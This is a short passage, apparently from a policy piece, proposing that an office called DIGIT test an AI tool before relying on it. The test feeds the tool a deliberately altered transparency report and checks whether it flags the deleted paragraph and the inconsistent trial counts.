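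DIGIT could also test the tool before relying on it. An official could take a company's old transparency report, delete the paragraph about outside evaluators, change 2,000 trials to 400 in one place but not another, and check whether the model flags the omission and the inconsistency. The test would take an afternoon, and the office should repeat it whenever it changes models.
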